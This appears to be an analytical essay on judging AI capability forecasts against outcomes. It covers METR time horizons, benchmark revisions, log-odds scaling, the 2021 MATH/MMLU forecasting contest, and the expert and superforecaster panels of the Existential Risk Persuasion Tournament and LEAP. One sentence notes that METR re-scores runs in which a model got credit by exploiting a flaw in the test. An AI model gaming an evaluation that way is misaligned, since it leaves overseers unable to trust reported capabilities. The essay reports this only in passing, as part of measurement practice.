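| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 1.1 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 0.8 |

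The third row looks paradoxical because better performance produces a shorter horizon. A few failures on trivial tasks make METR's fitted curve slope more gently. Because there are hardly any very long tasks to constrain the other end, the gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The ratios in the lower rows are rough because the 6.6-hour figure comes from a record without the same adjustments. Some errors cancel when two models attempt the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone, and it suggests a real jump. On METR's newer set of tasks, the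 horizon grew from about 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days, which is 1.2 doublings, compared with the 0.4 implied by Cotra's path.

Cotra also pointed to results that do not depend on the fitted curve. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time. But only five of the 19 had measured human times; the rest were estimates.

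### Tools, budgets and training data

A question may impose conditions that the release does not meet. For example, it may forbid calculators, as the 2021 contest did for MATH, while the company's headline score comes from a model that can run code. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audits the public record on 62 AI systems and treats each score as depending on the model, the benchmark version, how the model is prompted or run as an agent, the computing budget and the scoring procedure. A change in any of the last four can raise the score without any improvement in the model.

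METR, for instance, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) for each model after trying the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. It also limits the time and text the model may use, and staff re-score runs in which the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR's published figure depends on these choices, so a company's own result on the same tasks, with another scaffold and a larger budget, would not answer a question about that figure.

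Rules about training data can matter as much. Developers could train on the 34 of METR's 228 tasks that are public, although METR asks them not to. Dropping those tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Under a "private tasks only" rule, Opus 4.6 would have been almost exactly on Cotra's path.

That does not necessarily mean the model had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. METR's suite includes five of them, all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts on four of the five, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. METR suspects that the episode mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

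### Ceilings and the log-odds scale

Time horizons have no upper limit, so a logarithmic scale suits them. Percentage scores need a different scale, because a point is harder to gain near 100%. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

The usual remedy is to convert a score $p$, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

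On the log-odds scale, the step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 90%, the median forecast for the end of the year is 98%, and a new model scores 96% halfway through. A straight line in percentage points predicts 94%, so the model seems to be 2 points ahead. But the odds have to rise from 9:1 to 49:1 to reach the forecast, and the halfway point on the log scale is 21:1, or about 95.5%, so the model is only half a point ahead.

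On a multiple-choice test, guessing sets a floor, and wrong answers in the marking key may put the real ceiling below 100%. If guessing gives $g$ and the highest achievable score is $c$, a better scale is

$$\ln\frac{p-g}{c-p}$$

The choice of the ceiling $c$ matters most for scores near the top, where analysts are least sure of it. If the ceiling is 97% instead of 100%, a score of 96% is one point from perfect, and the forecaster's 98% would be impossible. Log-odds also magnify small differences at the extremes, so a few lucky answers can look like a large advance. An interval around the score, also converted to log-odds, shows when an apparent advance could be luck.

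### When the benchmark changes

On 29 January 2026, between Cotra's forecast and the release of Opus 4.6, METR replaced its set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes under Time Horizon 1.0 and about 5 hours 20 minutes under the new version. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the more important effect was a large increase in METR's estimates of the pace of progress.

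Costa took the seven systems in the audit with results on both versions and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. A slope of 1 would mean the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

If Cotra's median of 24 hours referred to the old version, she expected growth of 2.3 doublings. That becomes 2.8 doublings on the new version, and starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, her median becomes about 37 hours. The expectation for 5 February rises from 6.6 to 7.6 hours. Opus 4.6 is then 0.66 doublings ahead of that expectation instead of 0.85, so the change of version accounts for nearly a quarter of the apparent surprise.

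This correction is uncertain. Across the interval for the slope, the converted median ranges from 27 to 50 hours, and the calculation extrapolates a line fitted to seven systems well beyond the horizons they reached. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

The choice of scale also affects how a benchmark revision appears to change scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options and more reasoning. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in percentage points, which suggests that the new test widens the differences between models. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98, which is close to a constant shift. The two tests are not interchangeable on either scale, because the questions also changed.

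Cotra had expected another revision, since METR needed new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. She described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but probably around 40 hours in reality. METR then changed its tasks again in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, six weeks before her deadline. The fairest way to score her forecast would be to convert it to the new tasks first, using models tested on both the old and the new ones.

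### Results that nobody reports

The answer to a question about the longest reported horizon depends on which models' horizons get reported. METR warns that its list of horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models. Testing a model usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases altogether. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a measured horizon included GPT-5.5, which scores slightly above every earlier model on Epoch AI's index. If METR never measures the best model, the question can resolve low even if AI progresses as fast as forecasters expected.

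This gap is hard to fill with other sources. METR had measured 26 of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, and none of the 35 with downloadable weights. Its programme supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, so there is seldom a second source to check against.

If companies hold back poor scores, the published scores are also biased upward. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a score is a bell curve centred at 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the company will publish only a score above 80%. A published score of 83.4% is at the 75th percentile of the original forecast, but it is the median of the scores the forecaster should expect to see published. If no score appears, the forecaster should lower their estimate of the model, by an amount that depends on how often the company leaves out good results.

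### Several scores from one model

Companies often announce a model with a long table of benchmark results. A better model will tend to do better on all the benchmarks, so beating expectations on five of them does not amount to five independent surprises.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single component explained 90% of the variation in scores. It cites an earlier study of 591 models that put the figure at 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. The 90% figure may be too high because it comes from principal component analysis, which does not account for errors specific to one benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Even so, benchmarks clearly do not measure unrelated abilities,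 though many leaderboards naively assume they do, according to *AI Cartography* (2026).

Suppose a model scores 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast on each of five benchmarks. One such result has a tail probability of 6.7%, or 3.9 bits of surprisal. If the forecast errors were independent, the average of the five would have a tail probability of about 1 in 2,500, or 11.3 bits. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the tail probability of the average is 4.7%, or 4.4 bits, which is only half a bit more than for one benchmark.

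Surprisals can still be added if each one is calculated given the earlier results. After the first score, the forecaster should expect the second to be about 1.1 standard deviations above the original forecast. If the second score is 1.5 standard deviations above that forecast, its tail surprisal is then 1.8 bits instead of 3.9.

The relevant correlation is between forecast errors, but the published studies measure correlations between scores, which can be quite different. Scores are highly correlated in almost any sample that mixes weak old models with strong new ones, but a forecaster already knows that a new model will be better. The 0.75 in the example is therefore only illustrative, and someone with a record of past forecasts would do better to estimate the correlation from their own errors.

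A score that disagrees with the others can be the most informative. Cotra's January forecasts also included a median of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026, when the record was 154, set by Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line from 154 at that model's release to 169 at the end of 2026 implies a gain of 2.9 points by 5 February. Epoch has since re-estimated the scale and now gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.1, so gains are safer to compare than scores. GPT-5.3-Codex was 3.2 points above Gemini 3 Pro, and Opus 4.6 was 1.9 above. On this broader measure, the gain from the day's best model was close to what the forecast implied, and Opus 4.6 did not set a record. Its long time horizon therefore looks more like a strength in long software tasks, or a lucky measurement, than a jump in general ability.

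### Combining several forecasters

There are two common ways to combine several people's answers to the same question into one baseline. One is pooling, which averages the probabilities they gave to each outcome. The other is to take the median forecast.

The choice can decide whether a result counts as surprising. Suppose three forecasters predict the longest time horizon at the end of a year, with medians of 12, 24 and 48 hours. Each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The actual figure is 48 hours.

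| | Median forecaster | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80th percentile | 32 hours | 45 hours |
| Probability of 48 hours or more | 2.3% | 17% |
| Tail surprisal | 5.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

The pool is wider because it includes both the disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. It is the better baseline for a reader who had no reason to trust one forecaster over another, since that reader should have given real weight to 48 hours. The median forecast is better for describing how far off a typical forecaster was, and a single extreme forecast barely affects it.

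For any given band, the surprisal of the pooled forecast never exceeds the average surprisal of the group's members, because averaging probabilities limits the effect of the most mistaken member. Pooling can also make the forecast too vague. If the forecasters are all well calibrated but know different things, someone who combined their knowledge would be more confident than the pool.

Often only the forecasters' medians are public. The spread of these medians measures disagreement, which may be small even when every forecaster is very unsure. If three forecasters all give a median of 24 hours, the spread is zero, even though each may think 40 hours is possible. Where full distributions exist, they should be converted to the same date and benchmark version before being compared. Otherwise, a difference between two sets of tasks will look like a disagreement about AI.

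## The 2021 forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They entered probability distributions as well as best guesses, which makes it possible to measure how much the actual scores should have surprised them.

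The contest had six questions, four about benchmarks and two about computing power. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third was Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which measures how often a model classifies small photographs correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, and entries stayed open until the end of September. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by entering the probabilities they believe. One such rule would deduct money in proportion to surprisal.

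The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The MMLU record was about 49%, although the leaderboard that Steinhardt (2022) reproduced in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* also lists 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, dated July 2020. The crowd expected MATH scores of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the last figure startling and wrote in August 2021 that he was not sure his own range would have included 50%.

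### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Residual (points) | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Upper part, inside the interval |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Lower part, inside the interval |

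The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's central 90% intervals, so each had a tail probability below 5%, or a tail surprisal of more than 4.3 bits. If the crowd had been well calibrated and its errors independent, the probability of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%. The errors were probably not independent, since MATH and MMLU both test language models.

The MATH record rose by 43.4 points, 7.5 times the 5.8 points the crowd had expected. On the log-odds scale, the gain was about four times the expected one. On the crowd's forecast path, the record would have reached 50.3% around the end of May 2025, so the result came roughly 35 months early.

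Accuracy on MMLU rose from 49% to 67.5%, a little over twice the gain the crowd had expected. DeepMind's Gopher had already beaten the forecast in December 2021, more than six months before the deadline, with a score of 60.0%. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the final figure on 29 March 2022. Anyone following the field then had three months to adjust their expectations, so the result was no longer surprising by the deadline on 30 June.

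Steinhardt found the shortfall on CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety properties were improving more slowly than capabilities. One result on one image benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the forecasters had thought the result reasonably possible.

### Minerva

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model that Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced on 30 June, the day of the deadline. Google built it by further training PaLM, its general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Standard cleaning procedures often remove formulas from web text, but Google's kept them, so the model could learn from equations in mathematical notation.

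At test time, the prompt contained four worked examples and the model wrote its solution step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It had no calculator. For the headline score, the largest version wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that this voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few to get it right.

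The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 8.8% on MATH. The extra training raised that to 33.6% with one answer per problem, and voting raised it to 50.3%. The marking covered only final answers, so a model could get credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Google found that this happened in less than 8% of cases for the 62-billion-parameter version.

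Even without voting, the result would have been nearly 21 points above the forecast. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit both chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting to papers from 2022, so forecasters could not have read them before the contest closed in September 2021. They could still have allowed for someone finding better methods, particularly on a benchmark that few people had yet tried to solve.

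### What one day was worth

Steinhardt was told that the timing of Google's announcement was a coincidence. If the deadline had been 29 June, the record would still have been 6.9%, as it was when the contest opened. Dyer and Gur-Ari list that figure as the best published score. (Cotra dates the paper itself to 29 June, in which case the deadline would have had to be 28 June.) Because a record cannot fall, 6.9% was the lowest possible answer to the question.

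The effect on measured surprise depends on the shape of the crowd's distribution. A plausible assumption is a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred at 12.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7, because its 90% interval runs from about 4% to 32% and excludes 50.3%, as the real interval did. The 17% of the curve below 6.9% can represent the chance of no new record.

| | Deadline 30 June | Deadline 29 June |
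|---|---|---|
| Record | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| Residual in points | +37.6 | −5.8 |
| Residual in log-odds | +1.94 | −0.67 |
| Outcome percentile | 99.7 | 17 or lower |
| Tail surprisal | 8.5 bits | 2.6 bits |

With the earlier deadline, the contest would have gone down as a mild disappointment about AI and mathematics.

The 6.9% also understated what models could do by then. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public, under the same conditions as Minerva, and it scored 19.1%. If someone had published that score a few weeks earlier, a contest ending on 29 June would have resolved 6.4 points above the forecast, at about the 75th percentile of the assumed curve. Part of the jump on 30 June therefore came from earlier progress that nobody had measured.

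If the contest had asked when a model would first score 50%, the result would have depended much less on the exact day Google announced Minerva. The crowd's forecasts implied late May 2025, so the milestone would have come about 35 months early whether the announcement was on 30 June or 1 July.

### Were the forecasters at fault?

Later that year Steinhardt gave a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), at a workshop on AI and mathematics. Progress had been faster than the forecasters predicted, but perhaps only because they had forecast badly, and he considered several reasons why they might have.

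One was money. He calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $20 per person for each benchmark and year. For 2022 it was probably lower, since only $3,000 of the $30,000 total went to that year. Split evenly across six questions, that comes to $7 or $8 per person for each question, too little to pay for much research.

Another was Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), recalled that this limit had severely constrained some predictions. The participant also suspected that displaying current scores had led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores.

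A cap like this can inflate the measured surprise. The MMLU result was 10.4 points above the forecast. For a forecaster who believed the standard deviation was 10 points, the tail surprisal would have been 2.7 bits. If the interface had limited the same forecaster to 5 points, it would have been 5.7 bits, and the additional 3 bits would reflect the software rather than the forecaster's beliefs.

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest and published his predictions, later described how far the cap had affected him. He had expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He thought there was about a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. On MATH, he had not used the full width the cap allowed. He would probably have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible interface, but he was 90% sure that the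 result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile, and he called the forecast quite poor. So the cap may explain a good part of the miss on MMLU, but very little of the miss on MATH. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, from July 2022, Lifland gave the MATH result as one reason for moving his median date for very advanced AI forward to 2050.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They predicted the best MATH score in 2026, using different software that put no limits on the shape of their distribution. The 50.3% that Google's Minerva scored in June 2022 was at about their 75th percentile, meaning they had thought it about 75% likely that the record in 2026 would be lower than that.

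The record can only rise, so to be consistent, Samotsvety could have given at most a 25% chance to a score that high by June 2022. The surprisal was therefore at least 2 bits. It was presumably much larger, since the 25% allowed for four more years of progress, but the group did not state a forecast for 2022.

The forecasters had evidence that record scores on a new benchmark often jump soon after it appears, which should have made them less confident. A reader pointed out to Steinhardt that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. One example chosen after the event proves little, but Steinhardt also saw early jumps in a published chart of progress on many datasets. A forecaster who had looked at such cases in 2021 would probably have kept a low median but added a much longer upper tail.

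Steinhardt believed the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants. Nobody had recorded researchers' predictions, so he argued from his own case. He had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too optimistic, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence about researchers in general, and a year later he partly changed his mind. He wrote that his impression of experts had come from hallway conversations, and that those who made formal predictions in a 2022 tournament did rather well.

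### The second year

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's exercise with his research group. He considered how much easy improvement was left, how fast records had moved on other benchmarks, and how often laboratories published relevant papers. He used the publication rate to estimate the probability that the record would barely move, as would have happened in 2022 if the deadline had been earlier.

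He counted about 1.7 major language-model papers a year and guessed that there were 1.1 a year on mathematics. If papers arrive at random at those rates, the chance of a year with none is 18% for language models and 33% for mathematics. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of a year with neither, but he settled on 12%, partly because quiet years in the two fields would tend to coincide and partly because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

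His first median was 71%. He raised it to 73% after looking at Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, where the median was 74%. The full forecast was:

| Percentile | MATH score in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 66% |
| 50th | 73% |
| 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 90% |

The question resolved at 69.6%, the score an OpenAI paper reported for a fine-tuned GPT-4. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, 3.4 points below his median and 4.4 points below Metaculus's. Hypermind's July 2022 median of 64.1% was 5.5 points too low. Even so, Steinhardt judged Hypermind's MATH forecast better than his own and Metaculus's, because its distribution was narrower but still covered the result. He ranked Hypermind last overall because it missed by a wide margin on MMLU.

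The improvement should be interpreted cautiously. Everyone now knew about Minerva, and the record moved less than a third as far in log-odds as it had the year before. The successes of Steinhardt's forecast and the Metaculus forecast were also not fully independent, because he had adjusted his towards theirs. He also judged ambiguous cases, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy" because he had made a forecast himself.

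The same OpenAI paper had a method of choosing among answers that beat majority voting by about 10 points, but it was disqualified because its training had used data that the rules did not allow. Counting that score would have put the result close to 80%, at about the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. Progress looks slightly slower than he forecast under the official result and slightly faster under the disqualified one, though both are well within the range he expected.

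### The dispute over calculators

In August 2023 a reader pointed out to Steinhardt that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The score came too late for the June deadline, but it started an argument about whether results obtained with such tools should count.

The resolution rule Steinhardt had quoted the year before allowed models to use scratch space and any training that avoided the test set, but it did not mention tools. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores for MATH replied that the questions had always assumed no calculators, and that a clarification had appeared early in 2022. The clarification was in the comments on a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), where a participant in the other forecasts could easily have missed it.

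The commenter argued that MATH is supposed to test problem-solving. Many of its problems come from competitions that forbid calculators, and a short program can solve some of them by trying a thousand possible answers. The people who supplied the human scores also worked without calculators. Others objected that a language model is a program running on a computer and might already contain something like a calculator. The commenter replied that exams ban calculators but allow mental arithmetic, and that the line between a model with tools and one without is just as clear.

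Steinhardt's own forecast seems to have included some scores that the no-calculator rule would have excluded. In July 2022 he listed calculators among the ways scores might rise. He put the chance that someone would try one within a year at about 50%, provided that at least one company published a paper on mathematics.

The rule mattered even more in the first year. In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to write programs that output the answers. In the paper's June 2022 version, Codex solved 72.2% of a sample of MATH problems with no worked examples in the prompt, while a GPT-3 model without code solved 25.5%. When a program gave a wrong answer, the researchers added solved examples to the prompt and tried again, which raised Codex's score to 81.1%.

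These numbers are not directly comparable with Minerva's. The sample had only 90 problems, so chance could move the score by about 8 points either way, and the retries relied on knowing which answers were wrong. But under a rule that allowed programs and small samples, the record would have been above 70% weeks before Google's announcement. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been even further off, and Minerva would not have set a record.

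MATH and MMLU are both saturated now. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, while the Hypermind crowd had forecast 52% for a date six months later.

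## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Hypermind contest relied on whoever chose to enter for small prizes. For a panel, researchers select people for their expertise or forecasting record, ask them all the same questions, and keep the answers until the outcomes are known.

The survey's design largely determines whether researchers can later measure surprise against a panel's answers. They need to fix the wording and resolution rule for each question, record the date of every answer, and have the panel give probability distributions, not just best guesses. Repeating the questions shows whether the panel had already adjusted its forecasts before a release.

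Most panels ask for only a few percentiles. If a forecaster gives just the 25th, 50th and 75th, every result above the 75th has a tail surprisal of at least 2 bits, and the forecast can't distinguish a narrow miss from a tenfold one. If the forecaster also gives a 95th percentile, results above it have a tail surprisal of at least 4.3 bits.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the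 questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

The forecasts closed on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but participants had entered their first answers around July. Minerva had just raised the MATH record to 50.3%, yet the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt attributed the low figure to their overlooking Minerva, possibly because they ran out of time. He thought the AI experts might have done better simply because they had heard about it.

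Steinhardt also checked the final forecasts before they resolved. In August 2023 he used the Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the result, since it drew on an extra year of information. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four figures would have been 5% if the Metaculus forecasts had matched the panels'. The check depends on the accuracy of the later forecast, but it can show that a surprise is likely a year ahead.

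### How surprised the two groups should have been

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published a full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned AI performance. Two asked for the best scores in 2024 on MATH and MMLU, one concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and one asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

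| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal | Experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 bits | 24.6% | 2.2 bits |

The first three rows presumably give the probability of the actual score or higher, which would make them tail surprisals. The superforecasters' average surprisal of 3.7 bits is larger than the 3.4 bits that their average probability of 9.7% would give, because taking logarithms gives more weight to their very low Olympiad forecast.

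The rows add up to 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. If the four results were independent, the difference of 6 bits would mean that the experts gave them together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results were not independent, so that ratio greatly overstates the experts' advantage. If the four amounted to a single piece of evidence, the ratio would be closer to 3, which still favours the experts on AI.

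Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Forecasts about climate technology help explain how both findings can be true. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Their success in AI may have come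 partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be more accurate there.

### No change, the trend and the crowd

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm, but they did beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

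The comparison with a no-change rule is less damaging to the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rule does well on both. For example, it would have been almost exactly right about carbon capture. It does poorly on AI records, which are usually broken soon. Extrapolating the past trend is a more demanding baseline, and a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing to the extrapolation.

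Taking the participants' median on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. The median of a good panel is therefore a much safer baseline than any one member's forecast, and it should be shown alongside a trend line.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

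The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run results would show whose views about the distant future to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

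The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy data therefore give little support for inferring that the superforecasters, who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did, also underestimated AI's dangers.

The two may be related despite the near-zero correlation. The accuracy scores mix AI with topics such as hydrogen prices, and 38 questions are few for telling skill from luck. Still, someone can predict benchmark scores well without special insight into catastrophe, which depends on much more than the models' capabilities.

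### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 participants gave their last forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so almost any recent release looks very surprising against them. In June 2025 the institute began a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years, collecting new forecasts roughly every month.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their proven record is mostly in geopolitics, where it is often safe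 to predict that little will change.

Each survey, or wave, has its own theme, such as scientific discovery, robotics or AI research. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves and wrote explanations of their answers. Forecasts hardly differ between groups of experts, so economists and computer scientists provide much the same baseline. The public usually expects less than the experts do. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

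On many questions LEAP collects a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. Murphy and colleagues used these to divide the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and attributed about 49% to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The same result can therefore be more surprising under one expert's forecast than under the pool's. If both forecasts are normal distributions with the same median, and the expert's has about half the pool's variance, the expert's standard deviation is about 0.7 times the pool's. A result two of the pool's standard deviations above the median is then nearly 2.9 of the expert's standard deviations above it, and the tail surprisal is about 9 bits for the expert instead of 5.5 for the pool.

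The work-hours question also shows how the background information in a survey can shift a baseline. The researchers told respondents that generative AI assisted with about 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A respondent who multiplied the current level by nine would have given a forecast about twice as high with the newer figure, so part of any later surprise on this question may come from the outdated number.

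Panel members do not all answer every wave of a repeated survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) lists 277 experts in its second wave, about four fifths of the panel. If the optimists skip a wave, the median falls even though nobody has changed their mind. To measure how views of AI's eventual impact had changed between the first and eighth waves, the institute therefore used only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both.

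### A coding forecast that five problems overturned

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more. GPT-5.2 also reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

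A reader of the post pointed out that the test was small. The hard section had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no earlier model had solved.

The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still get five or more right about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the five-year lead depends on about three problems. The forecast was too low, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

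### The 80% time horizon in spring 2026

A better test came in the eighth wave, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. This is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 80% success instead of 50%. With natural logarithms in the formula for that curve, the two horizons have a simple relation:

$$h_{80}=h_{50}\,e^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

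When $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that becomes more consistent, with a steeper curve, can raise its 80% horizon without raising its 50% horizon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the three groups' medians. They are easiest to judge next to simple baselines. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the trend figures here assume that 80% horizons double as fast as 50% horizons have.

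| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Median member of the public | 3.0 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
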